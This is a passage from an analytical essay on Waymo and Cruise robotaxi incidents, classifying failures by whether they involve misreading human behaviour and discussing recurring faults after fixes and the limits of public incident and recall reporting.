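| Towed pickup, 2023 | forecasting movement | an unfamiliar object, not an unusual person |
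| Child in Santa Monica, 2026 | forecasting movement | the collision may have been unavoidable |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | inferring intention | two considerations in the wrong order |
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | reading a human instruction | a mistake by remote staff |
| Police traffic break, 2026 | reading a human instruction | inferring the officers' intention |
| Hidden police officer, 2026 | reading a human instruction | a lapse of memory |
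| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | reading a temporary layout | two considerations in the wrong order |
| Dark traffic lights, 2025 | reading a temporary layout | too few staff for a surge of requests |
| Cruise pedestrian, 2023 | unrelated to human behaviour | poor anticipation of the first crash |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | unrelated to human behaviour | – |
| Pole, gates and chains, 2024–25 | unrelated to human behaviour | – |

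Only one of the table's 12 rows, the traffic break, is a failure to understand people on both diagnoses. Six more are failures to understand people on the first diagnosis alone, and someone could accept every known fact about those six and still deny that a better model of human behaviour would have helped. The table therefore seems to support Cohen less than the first diagnosis suggests.

The cones that close a lane have a fixed meaning, which doesn't depend on who put them there or what that person is thinking, so a car can learn to obey them as it learns to obey a red light. Waymo's June remedy covered recognising construction zones and responding to them, but not predicting road workers. The closed lanes could still count as a human matter in a broader sense, because a road crew puts out cones to tell drivers something, and a car that ignores them has arguably ignored an instruction.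 Hogan takes a broad view of this kind, calling driving a social behaviour and expecting its social side to be the hard part for robotaxis.

The rows in the table cover different numbers of incidents, with 24 for closed freeway lanes and one for the traffic break. They also differ in harm. The only death in the table and the Cruise victim's injuries came from software that lost track of a person, not from a subtle misreading of what that person meant to do.

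Rarity doesn't neatly explain the list either. Towed pickups at odd angles and traffic breaks are rare, but school buses stop every school day and road crews often close lanes. A particular closure can still have an unusual layout, though, and Waymo's cars presumably handle most closures correctly.

Some problems came back after Waymo had fixed them. This happened with school buses, and also with freeway construction and floods, which have little to do with human behaviour. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it against one ring attack, and it then lost to variations. An update can remove the fault that engineers found without giving the policy whatever general idea a person uses to avoid all mistakes of that kind.

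### Failures that leave no record

All of this depends on which failures become public, and some are much easier to notice than others. The school bus in Austin had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so the school district has evidence when a car drives past. A car that ignores a road worker's wave on a quiet street may leave no evidence unless the worker complains or a bystander films it. Misread gestures could therefore be far more common than the table suggests. Waymo knows of incidents that outsiders would miss. It found the first school-bus case, which led to no citation, through its own monitoring.

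Companies also disclose little about causes. Recall filings have a field for the cause, which Waymo left blank in the filings on school buses and freeway construction and marked "not reported" in the one on the towed pickup. The sections on the defect and the remedy give some idea of the cause, but a company facing regulators and lawsuits has reasons to choose its words carefully. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from one company, and other fleets may not share its weaknesses.

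The most serious gap is that nobody publishes how often the cars meet each situation. During the autumn, Waymo's cars had 11 incidents at freeway lane closures and one at a traffic break. If they came across 1,000 closures and ten traffic breaks in that time, they failed at 1.1% of the closures and 10% of the breaks, and human behaviour was by far the harder problem. If they came across 1,000 of each, human behaviour was the easier one. Waymo could probably work out the real figures from its driving logs.
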